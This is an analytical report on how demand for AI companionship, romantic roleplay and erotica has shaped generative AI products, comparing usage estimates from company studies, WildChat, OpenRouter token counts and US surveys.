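# How Demand for Companionship and Erotic Uses Is Shaping Generative AI

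## Kinds of use, kinds of model, and what "shaping" means

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video on request. Its most familiar form is the chatbot, which holds a conversation by predicting each reply one small piece of text at a time. Image generators make pictures, usually from a written description. Companies market most of these products for work, study and search, but people also use them for friendship, romance, erotic fiction and pornography, and some firms sell products for little else.

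A general assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a chatbot sold for any purpose. A companion app, such as Replika, mainly offers an ongoing relationship or conversation with an AI character. However, the type of product does not determine how people use it. *Digital Companionship* (2025), an interview study of Replika and ChatGPT users, found that people moved between practical and emotional conversation on both.

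Researchers often put companionship and erotic uses under one heading. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) uses a single definition for companionship, dating, sexual exchange and roleplay. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "intimacy" for bonds with AI lovers, friends and even pets. Such a broad category is reasonable for an interview study about feelings, but it is a poor start for asking what the demand has changed, because a lonely person who wants a patient listener and a person who wants pornography want different things from a developer.

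### Five kinds of use

The most usable definitions come from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Its researchers used a model to sort about 4.5 million conversations for *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), and the study's *Appendix* (2025) includes the exact instructions they gave the model.

*Asking advice about relationships* means seeking guidance on dealing with other people. The model is an adviser, and the relationship is with someone else.

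*Companionship* means seeking friendship, social support, relief from loneliness or emotional connection from the model or from a character it plays. It can be platonic.

Roleplay is any conversation in which the model speaks as a character. *Romantic roleplay* centres on expressions of love or affection, and includes pretending to date, have a crush or be a couple.

*Erotic text or roleplay* is sexual writing, including stories in which the user plays no part. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) distinguishes producing sexual content from interactive sexual roleplay. Anthropic counts roleplay as sexual only if it describes sexual acts in detail, which excludes kissing, hugging and romantic interest.

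*Sexual images* are pictures or video of nudity or sexual acts that people make with image and video models. The term covers images of invented adults and of real adults who have agreed.

Platforms commonly use a vaguer label, NSFW ("not safe for work"), for sexual or otherwise adult material, and each sets its own definition. Even careful readers can disagree about what counts. For *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) each labelled the same 300 ChatGPT conversations by hand. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.90 on whether a conversation asked for fiction and 0.80 on whether it was sexually explicit. The model they then used to label more than half a million conversations found only 69% of those the humans had agreed were explicit, and 84% of the conversations it flagged were explicit. At those rates, the model's raw count would be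 roughly four-fifths of the true number (0.69 divided by 0.84). This correction is rough because the 300 conversations probably included only a few dozen explicit ones.

Counting rules also affect the totals. Anthropic allowed several labels per conversation. *How People Use ChatGPT* gave each message exactly one of 24 topics, as a co-author explains in the newsletter forklightning. *Me and My Bot* (2026) assigned one topic to each Reddit post, so a post mainly about companionship that also described erotic roleplay was counted only as companionship. The same chat could therefore count toward three totals in one study and one in another.

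### What falls outside: abuse

Sexual images made of real people without their consent do not count as a sixth kind of use. Whoever asks for such an image may be acting on a sexual taste, but the person in it is neither a customer nor a willing participant. The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) defines consent as "an affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization", free from force, fraud or coercion. It calls a fake a "digital forgery", meaning an intimate image of an identifiable person, made or altered with software, that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real one. Agreeing to the creation of an image is not the same as agreeing to its publication.

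The term "non-consensual intimate imagery" covers more than the offence in the Act, which concerns publishing such images or threatening to. It also includes fakes that the maker never shows anyone and fakes too crude to fool a viewer.

All sexual material involving children is also a separate category. The *Overview of Terms and Recommendations* (2025) from ECPAT, which campaigns against the sexual exploitation of children, advises against "child pornography" and "child erotica" because "pornography" and "erotica" suggest consenting adults. It recommends "child sexual abuse material", which includes computer-generated images and drawings. INTERPOL's *Appropriate terminology* lists such AI-generated material among forms of technology-facilitated child sexual exploitation and abuse. Abuse is still part of these products' history, mostly because it has given companies and governments reasons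 to restrict them.

### Three hard cases

A user might ask a model to narrate a quest and play a prince, and two hours in, the prince and the user's character might fall in love. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) saw many such mixtures in the descriptions that users write for chatbots on Character.AI, a platform for making and sharing AI characters. They separated intimate roleplay, which focuses on a relationship, from narrative exploration, which focuses on a setting or plot, and found that the two overlap. One description cast the user as a tourist in Romania who likes the prince.

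Their "intimate" category covers both romance and sex, so it is not enough on its own to classify the quest. Judged by content, the quest is roleplay from its first line, romantic roleplay from the first declaration of love, and erotic roleplay only if the scene later describes sexual acts in detail. Counting by conversation may then classify the whole evening as romance, while counting by message classifies only a tenth of it that way. If either character is a child, sexual content is abuse material, even in a fantasy setting.

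A novelist drafting a sex scene is producing erotic text but not roleplaying, since the novelist is not in the scene. Anthropic's study would have excluded this use because the researchers first removed non-interactive fiction, reasoning that its users treat Claude as a tool and not as a conversational partner. That filter also removes erotica that readers request for pleasure. Gupta and colleagues counted both novelists' drafts and erotica requested for pleasure, but could not tell them apart because the users were anonymous. They found that some people repeatedly requested variations on one story, sometimes for months, which looks more like reading than drafting, though novelists also revise.

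Platform rules may depend on context that the text does not show. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI began permitting written erotica "in appropriate contexts" in February 2025. The Substack writer thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, noted that the rules also allowed the model to rework such material when a user supplied it, as a novelist might with a draft.

The last case is a widow who asks a general assistant for help with funeral letters, comes back most nights, and starts calling the assistant "love". In parts of Britain people politely call shopkeepers "love", so the word alone is weak evidence of romance. Help with the letters falls under none of the five uses. Asking how to talk to her in-laws is relationship advice, and coming back for comfort is companionship. The conversation becomes romantic roleplay when the two exchange expressions of romantic love and the model answers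 as a partner, because the model is then speaking as a character, whether or not she thinks of it as a game. Since the category depends partly on the model's replies, they are worth measuring too. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) includes an automatic test for pet names in the assistant's messages.

Her gradual slide is not unusual. Anthropic noticed that long counselling and coaching conversations occasionally turned into companionship. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed popular posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners, and found more accounts of relationships that grew out of practical use than of relationships users had sought. Because people can drift into companionship this way, survey wording matters. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), about one participant in eight chose companionship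 as the main reason for using a chatbot, yet half described the bot in words such as "friend" or "partner".

### Tokens, weights and fine-tunes

Companies measure and bill the use of a model in tokens, units of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. Long conversations inflate token counts, because the model normally processes the whole exchange again before each reply. In a conversation of fifty turns, each with 50 tokens from the user and 200 from the model, the new text comes to 12,500 tokens, but the model processes about 319,000. Roleplay tends to run long, so its share of tokens can be far larger than its share of users.

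A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what it produces. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machine and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers can use the model only through a service that the developer or a partner controls.

A base model is the general model from which people make specialised versions. A fine-tune is one such version, trained further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as romance novels or chat logs.

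An adapter, often called a LoRA (for "low-rank adaptation"), is a small add-on file that changes a base model's output. It stores two thin tables, *A* and *B*, and the software adds their product to a large table of the model's weights, *W*, to get *W* + *BA*. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, an adapter of rank 16 stores 131,072 numbers, while a new version of the whole table would take 16.8 million. This is why hobbyists can make adapters cheaply and swap them in and out.

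### Where a safety filter can sit

A safety filter is any measure that stops a model from producing certain content. Developers can filter the training data by removing material before the model learns from it. OpenAI says it removes child sexual abuse material from its training sets so that its models do not develop the ability to produce it.

Developers can also train the model itself to refuse, by rewarding refusals. Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual roleplay, and cites this as one reason its study found so little of either.

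Automatic checks are separate programs that scan what users type or what the model returns. Character.AI ran a keyword check on new characters, but it missed some. Kieserman and colleagues found a public chatbot whose description called it a paedophile, and the chatbot was still up months after they reported it.

Product rules govern who may use a service and for what. In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), OpenAI said it was introducing software that estimates a user's age and would apply its under-18 settings whenever it was unsure.

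Where a restriction is applied matters most for open-weight models. Automatic checks and product rules are part of a company's service, so they don't apply when someone runs a model at home. Gaps in the training data still affect the downloaded model, and its trained refusals remain, although further fine-tuning can gradually remove them.

### Four channels and one test

"Shaping" can mean several different processes. One works through the volume of use. Developers learn from conversations what people want from a model, and from usage counts which models people choose for characters and stories, so heavy use can influence the next version even if it earns nothing.

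Money is a separate channel of influence, because a few people who pay well can matter more than many who pay nothing. Subscriptions, token bills and investors' expectations all help determine which products survive.

Enthusiasts also do unpaid work, making fine-tunes, adapters and chat programs and giving them away. Pang and colleagues describe sizeable communities around two of these free programs, SillyTavern and KoboldAI, whose members tune models and prompts for romance.

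Demand also shapes AI by prompting restrictions, such as filters, age checks and bans, and it can help reverse them. Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay in February 2023, and the outcry from its users helped bring the feature back for existing customers.

In this report, demand for companionship, romance or sexual material from AI "shaped" a feature if, without that demand, the feature would probably be absent or would have come later or in a different form. The comparison is with a world that has the same researchers, chips and investors, and the same demand for coding help and homework answers, but no demand for companionship or erotic uses.

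Many plausible examples of shaping don't count, because the change would probably have happened without demand for companionship or erotic uses. Roleplayers want a model that remembers the first chapter of a story, but lawyers with long contracts and programmers with large codebases also want long memory, so developers would very likely have added it anyway. The return of erotic roleplay to Replika clearly counts, though it was a small change to one product.

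It is harder to tell how far demand shaped OpenAI's October 2025 announcement that it would allow erotica. One commentator in Fortune took it as a signal to users who had been asking for it. But when OpenAI loosened its rules in February, the change covered violence as well as sex, and the company presented it as a retreat from "AI paternalism", which people with no interest in erotica had also complained about. Demand for erotica may have had more effect on the form the policy took than on OpenAI's decision to loosen its rules.

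Evidence that demand shaped a model or product comes from comparing similar models or firms that faced different demand, from the order of events, and from the reasons developers give. Those reasons deserve less weight, because a firm seeking banks or schools as customers has a motive to play down sex. Restrictions need particular care because developers would filter child sexual abuse material even if no adult wanted erotica from a chatbot. Only the part of a restriction that goes beyond blocking that material can count as an effect of adult demand.

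## How much of the use of general chatbots is romantic or sexual

Published estimates run from less than 0.1% of conversations to about 10%, and the most detailed come from four collections of real chats. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's own records, and six of the seven researchers held positions at the company. Anthropic counted emotional and sexual uses of Claude. Gupta and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. The newest count, *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), is independent of the companies. It used the full histories of 300 regular ChatGPT users, who requested them under European data-protection law and donated them.

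| Study | Source and period | Unit | Shares found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT consumer accounts, May 2024 to June 2025 | One message from each of about 1.1 million conversations | Relationships and personal reflection 1.9%; games and role play 0.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude Free and Pro accounts, 6 to 18 April 2025 | 4,459,238 conversations | Affective 2.9%; companionship and roleplay under 0.5%; romantic or sexual roleplay under 0.1% |
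| Gupta and colleagues | WildChat, April 2023 to May 2024 | 573,453 English conversations | Fiction 34%; sexually explicit 10% |
| Karnam and colleagues | 300 donated ChatGPT histories, January 2023 to October 2025 | About 135,000 conversations | Roleplay 6.4% |

### What the company figures count

Personal and emotional conversations made up 2.9% of use at Anthropic and 1.9% of ChatGPT use, but both categories include much more than romance. Anthropic's "affective" category covers every conversation that people began for emotional or psychological reasons, and most of those were requests for advice or coaching. OpenAI's instructions to the model that sorted ChatGPT messages, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, describe its category as personal reflection or "seeking advice on relationships and feelings". Asking how to make up with a sister therefore counts there alongside confiding in an AI girlfriend.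 Microsoft's *It's About Time* (2025) reports growth in the use of its Copilot assistant for guidance on relationships, which is also advice rather than romance.

The other ChatGPT category, games and role play, is more relevant, although it includes any interactive game or simulation. It accounts for 0.4% of the roughly 2.6 billion messages consumers sent ChatGPT each day in June 2025, or about 10 million a day. Chatterji and colleagues did not count the romantic messages separately, but if they made up a tenth of the category, there would be about a million a day.

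The true figure is probably higher, because the team chose conversations at random and then took one message from each. A roleplay of 200 messages was therefore no more likely to be picked than a single quick question. The weights they describe match the sample to each day's traffic, not to the length of conversations. If roleplays averaged 30 user messages and other chats averaged six, 0.4% of conversations would contain about 2% of all messages, or roughly 50 million a day. Six is the average that Karnam and colleagues found among their donors. The 30 is a guess, but any average above six would raise the share.

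Anthropic's figure of "under 0.1%" means fewer than 4,500 of nearly 4.5 million conversations, which is near the limit of what its method can detect. Anthropic tested its model's labels against those of three people on 100 conversations that users had chosen to share, and the model agreed with them on the type of conversation 84% of the time. But if only one conversation in a thousand is romantic or sexual roleplay, a hundred typical conversations will probably contain none, so the test could not show how often the model misses them. The model can also overcount, as Anthropic noticed that one group of conversations labeled as romantic roleplay looked more like advice about real relationships. The true rate could plausibly be 0.2% or 0.05%, but 5% is implausible because the model would have had to miss 49 out of every 50 such conversations.

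### One conversation in ten

The WildChat dataset is very different. The research institute Ai2 built it by offering free chatbots running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Visitors needed no account but had to agree twice to the release of their conversations.

Gupta and colleagues used a model that flagged 57,724 of the English conversations, or 10%, as sexually explicit. Correcting for the errors found in their hand check raises the estimate to about 12%. If 84% of the flagged conversations were explicit, that makes about 48,500, and if the model caught only 69% of all the explicit ones, the total is about 70,000. This estimate is rough because a sample of 300 conversations would have contained only about 36 explicit ones, and a different 300 could easily have given 9% or 15%. The model was also given only the first three exchanges of each conversation,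 so it would have missed stories that turned sexual later.

Figures like these have influenced what the public thinks chatbots are for. Willison's *What do people really ask chatbots?* introduced a Washington Post analysis of 458 WildChat queries with the words "a lot of sex and homework", but the Post's largest category, at 21%, covered all creative writing and roleplay, sexual or not.

WildChat seems to have drawn an unusually large share of people who wanted stories, but not of people who wanted to chat. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a larger release of WildChat with the 2024 conversations of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among people who used each service on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6% of WildChat conversations and 3.5% of Copilot conversations. Small talk made up 2.4% of both.

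### A few hundred people

The 10% figure also depends heavily on a small group. In WildChat, 2% of users produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Based on the paper's estimate of the number of users, that is at most about 200 people, who average nearly 800 conversations each. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, fiction fell from 34% of the total to 7.1%.

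Many of those conversations nearly repeated earlier ones. The most prolific user opened the same piece of video-game fan fiction thousands of times over several months. Among the top 2% of repeat fiction users, 69% of opening prompts were near-copies of earlier ones, and among the ten heaviest users, 85% were. Someone who starts over to get a different ending adds a conversation to the count each time.

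The 7.1% covers all fiction, explicit or not. Across the whole collection, 27% of fiction was explicit. If the same rate held when each user was counted once, explicit fiction would make up about 2% of that count. The actual share could be higher or lower, since occasional visitors may want different stories from enthusiasts. Still, the same logs could plausibly yield 10% when every conversation counts and 2% when every visitor counts once.

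Hicke and Tomlinson's findings conflict with this account. In their data, lighter WildChat users did more creative writing (21.6%) than those active on more than 25 days (about 15%). Their release of the dataset extends later and covers many languages, and their category includes editing. They also rank people by days of use, while Gupta and colleagues rank them by number of conversations. These differences may or may not explain the conflict. Both teams agree that WildChat is not a sample of ordinary users, but they disagree about how much of that is due to a small number of enthusiasts.

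The donated ChatGPT histories again suggest that roleplay is more common among heavy users. Roleplay was the third most common topic, after health and finance, at 6.4% of conversations, sixteen times the 0.4% that Chatterji and colleagues found for ChatGPT. Part of the difference must come from the choice of participants, because Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. Part may come from labelling, since their model chose the right topic 70% of the time in a hand check. The sample of 300 is also small enough that a few people could determine the result. The donors averaged 460 conversations each, so 19 average donors who did nothing but roleplay would produce the whole 6.4%.

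The same study shows the effect more directly in a second measure. Karnam and colleagues labelled each turn (one user message and its reply) by the role ChatGPT played. It was a companion in 14.2% of all turns, but for the average participant, companion turns made up only 5.7% in May 2024 and 9.1% by mid-2025. The pooled figure is higher because people who treat ChatGPT as a companion also talk to it more than others do. The study has no category for sexual use, so these figures don't measure it.

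Anthropic reported that its results did not depend on heavy users, because no type of affective conversation averaged more than 1.15 conversations per user in the sample. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a random sample of a small fraction of all conversations will include even a very heavy user only once or twice. Such users still affect the percentage in proportion to how many conversations they have.

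Surveys give far larger numbers than shares of messages do, because they count someone who used a chatbot this way once the same as someone who does so every day. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that 33% of a sample of 2,028 UK adults had turned to AI, mostly general assistants, for company or emotional support in the previous year.

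### Headings, refusals and open access

WildChat's 10% is a hundred times Claude's 0.1%. Different definitions explain much of the gap. Anthropic removed non-interactive stories before counting, and about nine in ten of the explicit WildChat conversations were fiction. Counting each WildChat visitor once gives a share of roughly 2%. If one in twenty of those explicit conversations was a true back-and-forth roleplay, with the four user messages that Anthropic required, the share would be 0.1%. The one in twenty is an assumption, but the calculation shows that counting rules could explain the gap even if no one hid anything.

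The 24 topics used to classify ChatGPT use include none for erotica. An erotic story would go under writing fiction, a novelist's draft sex scene under editing, a sexual picture under creating an image, and a "good morning" to an AI boyfriend quite possibly under greetings and chitchat. So sexual use could exceed the 0.4% classified as games and role play.

The same paper does imply a rough upper limit on erotic stories. Fiction was the rarest of its five kinds of writing, below translation at 4.5% of messages, so erotic stories would have made up less than 4.5% even if every request for fiction had been for erotica. Some erotica will have been classified in other categories, but WildChat's 10% or 12% is very unlikely to hold for ChatGPT as a whole.

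Giving each item a single label can hide sexual content in other kinds of data too. In *Me and My Bot*, fewer than 8% of the Reddit posts about relationships with an AI were mainly about sexual roleplay, but others may have mentioned it in passing. *Me and My Bot* adds that people may keep the subject out of public forums. Forum posts can also make companionship look more common than it is. One widely quoted ranking put therapy and companionship first among all uses of generative AI, which Chatterji and colleagues attribute to its source, a hand-picked collection of online posts and articles.

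Refusals reduce both romantic and sexual use and the measured amount of it. If someone asks Claude to play a lover in an explicit scene, Claude declines, and the person tries once more and leaves, the conversation has only two user messages, so Anthropic's four-message rule excludes it. The WildChat classifier flagged requests, so a similar exchange there could count as explicit even if the chatbot had refused. People who expect a refusal also stop asking or move to a service that allows such scenes, and then no classifier can count them. The Claude figure therefore covers only the demand that remains despite refusals, and Anthropic cautions against applying it to products built for roleplay.

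The 0.4% figure for ChatGPT covers use under two sets of rules. The sample runs from May 2024 to June 2025, and OpenAI began to allow written erotica in some contexts in February 2025.

Easier access better explains why WildChat had so much more sexual material. The service was free, required no login and did not impose the usage limits of an ordinary account. Refusals built into the models cannot explain the difference, because WildChat ran the same families of models as ChatGPT. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the service may have drawn people keen to test what the models would write, as well as people in countries where ChatGPT was not available. Some visitors surely held back because they had agreed to publication, but Gupta and colleagues doubt that everyone read the notice.

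### Have the companies under-reported?

Gupta and colleagues accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of not being fully forthright. They write that neither company's usage reports mention erotic or pornographic content, and that neither company has much financial reason to publish such figures. They acknowledge that the companies may have included erotica in a larger category.

The charge fits OpenAI's study well, because a reader could not learn from it whether sexual use of ChatGPT is 0.1% or 3%. Even so, *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI's public summary of the results, called self-expression, the group that contains roleplay, a "niche" activity. The charge fits Anthropic less well. Its reports on work tasks leave the subject out, but its June 2025 study defines sexual roleplay plainly and gives a combined figure for sexual and romantic roleplay.

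Anthropic also checked whether it had missed a large category. It had a model judge separately whether each of 116,015 conversations was emotionally significant to the user, with "exploring emotional/sexual themes" listed among the signs to look for. Of the conversations marked as significant, 86% already belonged to one of the study's categories. The rest were often questions about medical matters, dreams or poems. A large amount of uncounted sexual chat should have appeared among them. The main uncertainty for Claude is how many erotic stories it writes on request, which the check could not detect because Anthropic had again removed content creation first.

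OpenAI's method could count only the categories that the researchers had named in advance. To protect privacy, no one on the team read any messages, and the software returned only the labels they had asked for. Chatterji and colleagues did, however, test their classifiers on WildChat and publish labels for 100,000 of its messages, and Gupta and colleagues have released their own labels for WildChat's fiction. Where the two sets overlap, a researcher could see how often explicit stories were labelled "games and role play", "write fiction" or another of the 24 topics. That would show whether OpenAI's scheme hides erotica under other headings, but to measure how much erotica there is on ChatGPT, OpenAI would have to add a heading for it and run the count again.

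Even with a new category, OpenAI's sample would still exclude deleted conversations, banned accounts, users who opted out of sharing their messages for training, visitors who were not logged in, and users who gave an age under 18. People with intimate chats have more reason than most to delete them or opt out, so these exclusions probably lower the measured sexual share, by an amount only OpenAI could estimate.

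## Roleplay on open-weight models

Games and role play made up 0.4% of sampled ChatGPT conversations, but roleplay takes up more than half of all tokens on open-weight models, by one large count from OpenRouter. OpenRouter gives people and programs access to hundreds of models through one account. Users pick a model and pay by the token, and OpenRouter passes each request to a company that runs the model. The service offers both open and closed models, so researchers can compare how people use each.

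*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter up to the end of November 2025. Three of its five authors worked at OpenRouter. The other two, including the lead author, worked at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z).

### How the study sorted requests

The study used topic labels, without access to the prompts themselves. OpenRouter took a random sample of about 0.25% of requests, from users who had agreed to share data in return for a discount, and ran the first 1,000 characters of each prompt through a Google service that assigns topics to text. It dropped topics with a confidence score below 0.5. The study grouped Google's topics into broader categories such as programming, translation and roleplay. Consistent labels began only in May 2025, so the results on use cover about seven months.

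A thousand characters is roughly 250 tokens. Character chat programs usually begin every prompt with instructions and a description of the character, and put the newest message at the end. The label therefore mostly reflects how someone set up the chat, and little of what happened later.

Most of the study's analyses also exclude prompts that fitted no category, so the percentages are probably shares of the tokens that received one. If a fifth of open-weight tokens had no category, a reported share of 52% would be about 42% of all open-weight tokens.

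### Where the roleplay went

Roleplay made up about 52% of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter, and programming made up 15% to 20%. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens on the platform, so roleplay on those models came to about 17% of the total. Across all models, open and closed, programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% by November.

People used different open-weight models for very different purposes. The most-used open-weight models on the service came from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and roleplay, casual chat and other entertainment often made up more than two thirds of their tokens. On Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, programming made up 40% to 60% of tokens. On Claude, a closed model, programming and technology made up more than 80%.

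Open models also gained share in roleplay during 2025. Closed models carried about 70% of roleplay tokens in May and 42% by late 2025. Over the same period, non-Chinese open models rose from 22% to 43%, which leaves about 15% for Chinese open models in late 2025. A caption in the study describes open-model traffic as evenly split between Chinese and non-Chinese models, which contradicts those figures, but the combined open share is 58% either way. Because these are shares of a changing total, closed models lost roleplay tokens in absolute terms only if the total grew by less than two thirds.

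Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the shift to open models' lighter content filters and ease of customisation, and some hobbyists build versions specifically for characters and stories. Filters cannot fully explain the shift, because closed models still had most of the roleplay in May. Lower prices would also explain it. A million tokens cost users about $0.39 on one popular DeepSeek model and $1.96 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after discounts for repeated text. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offered a closed model free through some consumer apps in late November, roleplay's share of its traffic rose. The open models tended to be cheaper and less restricted, so the two causes cannot be separated using the token counts.

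The paper also states that developers recognised the demand for roleplay and tailored their releases to it. That would be a clear case of demand shaping generative AI, but the paper offers no evidence about any developer's reasons.

### How much of it is sexual

Most of this roleplay carried no sexual label. Across open and closed models, nearly 60% of roleplay tokens fell under Google's topic for roleplaying games, 15.6% under resources for writers and 15.4% under adult content. Roleplay made up 52% of open-weight tokens, so if the same adult share applies there, about 8% of open-weight tokens went to roleplay with an adult label (0.52 × 0.154 = 0.08).

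The calculation assumes the same mix of topics on open and closed models. That is probably wrong, because people who want explicit scenes have a reason to choose models that refuse less. Open models' share of roleplay rose from 30% to 58% during the period. At the midpoint of 44%, if every adult token went to an open model, about 35% of open models' roleplay would be adult. That would be 18% of all open-weight tokens, more than double the simple estimate.

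The 1,000-character limit is another source of error. The classifier labels a conversation from its opening description, so it would miss a scene that turns sexual on the fortieth turn. It could also label small talk as adult because the character description is sexual. The first error seems likely to be more common, because a character without an explicit description can still end up in an explicit scene.

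Aubakirova and colleagues are also inconsistent about where adult material belongs. The PDF of their study places Google's adult topic within roleplay, but the web version lists it as a separate category. Both versions report the 15.4% as part of roleplay, which supports the PDF's classification. If adult prompts were a separate category, some erotic use would fall outside the 52%, and the 8% estimate would be too low.

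Aubakirova and colleagues report no separate share for romance or companionship. They infer from the games label that people use the models as "character engines" more than as casual chatbots. But a description of a jealous prince could easily count as a roleplaying game whether the story becomes a fight or a romance.

### Tokens and people

Because each new message re-sends the conversation so far, long chats inflate roleplay's share of tokens. If a roleplay lasts 100 turns and each turn adds 300 tokens of new text, the repeated text alone comes to

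300 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 99) = 300 × 4,950 = 1,485,000 tokens.

A 100-turn story uses about 1.5 million prompt tokens for 30,000 tokens of new text, because each turn resends the earlier ones. Someone who asks 100 unrelated questions of the same length uses only the 30,000. The repeated text grows with the square of the conversation's length, so a 200-turn story needs about four times as much.

The total can't keep growing this way because a model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once, is limited. To save money, many apps drop old turns before they reach that limit. In this example, an app that re-sends only the last 8,000 tokens would send about 690,000 in total, less than half as many as it would without the cutoff.

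Roleplay used about three times as many tokens as programming on open-weight models, and long chats do not explain that lead. Coding agents, which use a model to write and test software over many steps, also re-send context. Programming requests routinely exceed 20,000 prompt tokens, and Aubakirova and colleagues found them three to four times as long as general ones. Counted by requests, roleplay's lead over programming was probably even larger. Token counts do exaggerate roleplay's size relative to short tasks such as translation or factual questions.

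The 52% looks less dramatic when roughly converted into messages. The ten largest developers of open-weight models accounted for 33.8 trillion tokens over the study's 13 months, and 52% of that is 17.6 trillion. If the average roleplay request used 4,000 tokens, that would be 4.4 billion messages, or about 11 million a day. The 4,000 is a guess, set below the late-2025 average of 5,400 for all requests because coding raises that average. The estimate also assumes that the 52% share held before May, when nobody was measuring it.

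On those assumptions, roleplay on OpenRouter's open-weight models produced roughly 10 million messages a day, about as many as the low estimate for games and role play on ChatGPT. Some 220,000 people sending 50 messages a day each could produce that many.

### What OpenRouter's figures leave out

The study does not cover people who run models on their own computers. Mozilla.ai's *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* makes this objection to the study's finding that small models were losing ground, and Aubakirova and colleagues accept that users most often run small models themselves. Privacy is a good reason to keep erotic chats on one's own computer, so the omission probably lowers the study's adult share. Its effect on the overall roleplay share is less clear, since programmers also run models on their own computers.

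OpenRouter's figures also leave out companies that buy directly from a developer, a much larger group. *State of AI*, a16z's own account of the study, put OpenRouter's traffic at over a trillion tokens a day in late 2025, compared with about 8.6 trillion for OpenAI's developer service alone. A bank with a contract for customer service software would not show up in OpenRouter's figures, nor would a companion app that runs its own models.

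OpenRouter is also particularly convenient for roleplayers. Its guide, *Best Roleplay (RP) & Creative Writing AI Models by Usage*, explains how to connect the service to Janitor AI, a site for creating and chatting with characters, and to the chat program SillyTavern. The 52% is therefore good evidence about a popular service for developers and enthusiasts, but weak evidence about open-weight models in general. The discount for sharing data could bias the sample either way, by attracting hobbyists on a budget or deterring people with intimate chats.

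a16z invests in AI companies, and the study concludes that heavy roleplay reveals "a substantial opportunity for consumer-facing applications", including ones built on emotional engagement. OpenRouter, for its part, benefits when people treat its traffic as representative of the whole market. These interests are no reason to distrust the token counts. They are a reason to be careful with the conclusions the authors draw from them.

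### Has the share held in 2026?

Roleplay still looked large in early 2026. In a snapshot of OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings*, Janitor AI was the biggest app that shared its usage publicly, with 50.2 billion tokens, just ahead of the coding agent Kilo Code with 46.2 billion. Six character chat and roleplay apps together had about 80 billion tokens, or 30% of the total for the top 20, but four coding tools together already had more, about 123 billion. The roleplay share fits the study, whose figures imply that roleplay made up about 30% of all tokens on open and closed models combined (17% divided by 0.58).

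In the 30 days to late October 2026, OpenRouter counted 438 trillion tokens on its ten most-used models, over four times as many as the entire study covered. That is nearly 15 trillion a day, up from about one trillion in late 2025. To keep its share of tokens, roleplay would have had to grow about fifteenfold in less than a year.

The app figures are far lower. OpenRouter's *Roleplay Rankings*, an undated list from 2026, gives about 63 billion tokens for 18 apps, including 31.2 billion for Janitor AI, but does not state the period. Even if all those tokens came from a single day, they would be about 0.4% of October's daily traffic. Many roleplayers use apps that are not on the list, and the listed apps may have grown since. Even a figure ten times as high would be only about 4%.

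Roleplay's share of open-weight tokens has probably fallen sharply too. According to *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026), Chinese open-weight models alone made up more than half of OpenRouter's usage by the summer. If open-weight models accounted for only half of October's traffic, the same generous allowance for roleplay would be about 9% of their tokens, down from 52%.

This estimate is indirect because the main leaderboard for October counts tokens by model, not by use, and the list of top roleplay models ranks them by all their traffic, including coding. A direct estimate would require rerunning the 2025 classification on 2026 requests.

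Roleplay's share of tokens could shrink even if just as many people roleplay. Software agents can send requests all day without anyone typing, so they can increase token use much faster than people in conversation. But a developer who uses token counts to decide what to build would have seen roleplay as the leading use of open-weight models in 2025, and would probably see it as a minor one now.

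## Companion apps: who uses them and for what

Token counts don't measure how many people want an AI friend or lover, because one devoted roleplayer can use more tokens than thousands of casual visitors. Recent survey estimates for American adults range from about 2% to 35%, depending mostly on what the pollsters asked.

### American adults

The strongest sample is in *Americans and AI 2026*, for which the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) is a national survey, separate from the 2025 Stanford study of Character.AI users with the same title. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) is a poll of 1,000 adults. *Counterfeit Connections* (2025) comes from the Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage.

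| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 adults, February 2026 | Ever use chatbots for companionship | 4% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Same | Ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | 2,555 of the same adults | Ever use Character.AI | 3% |
| Elon's *The Rise of AI Companions* | 4,031 adults online, May 2026 | Used AI for any of seven social or personal purposes in the past six months | 27% |
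| Verasight | 1,000 adults, May 2026 | Ever used AI companion apps | 35% |
| Institute for Family Studies | US adults, 2025 | Ever chatted with an AI meant to simulate a romantic partner | 19% |

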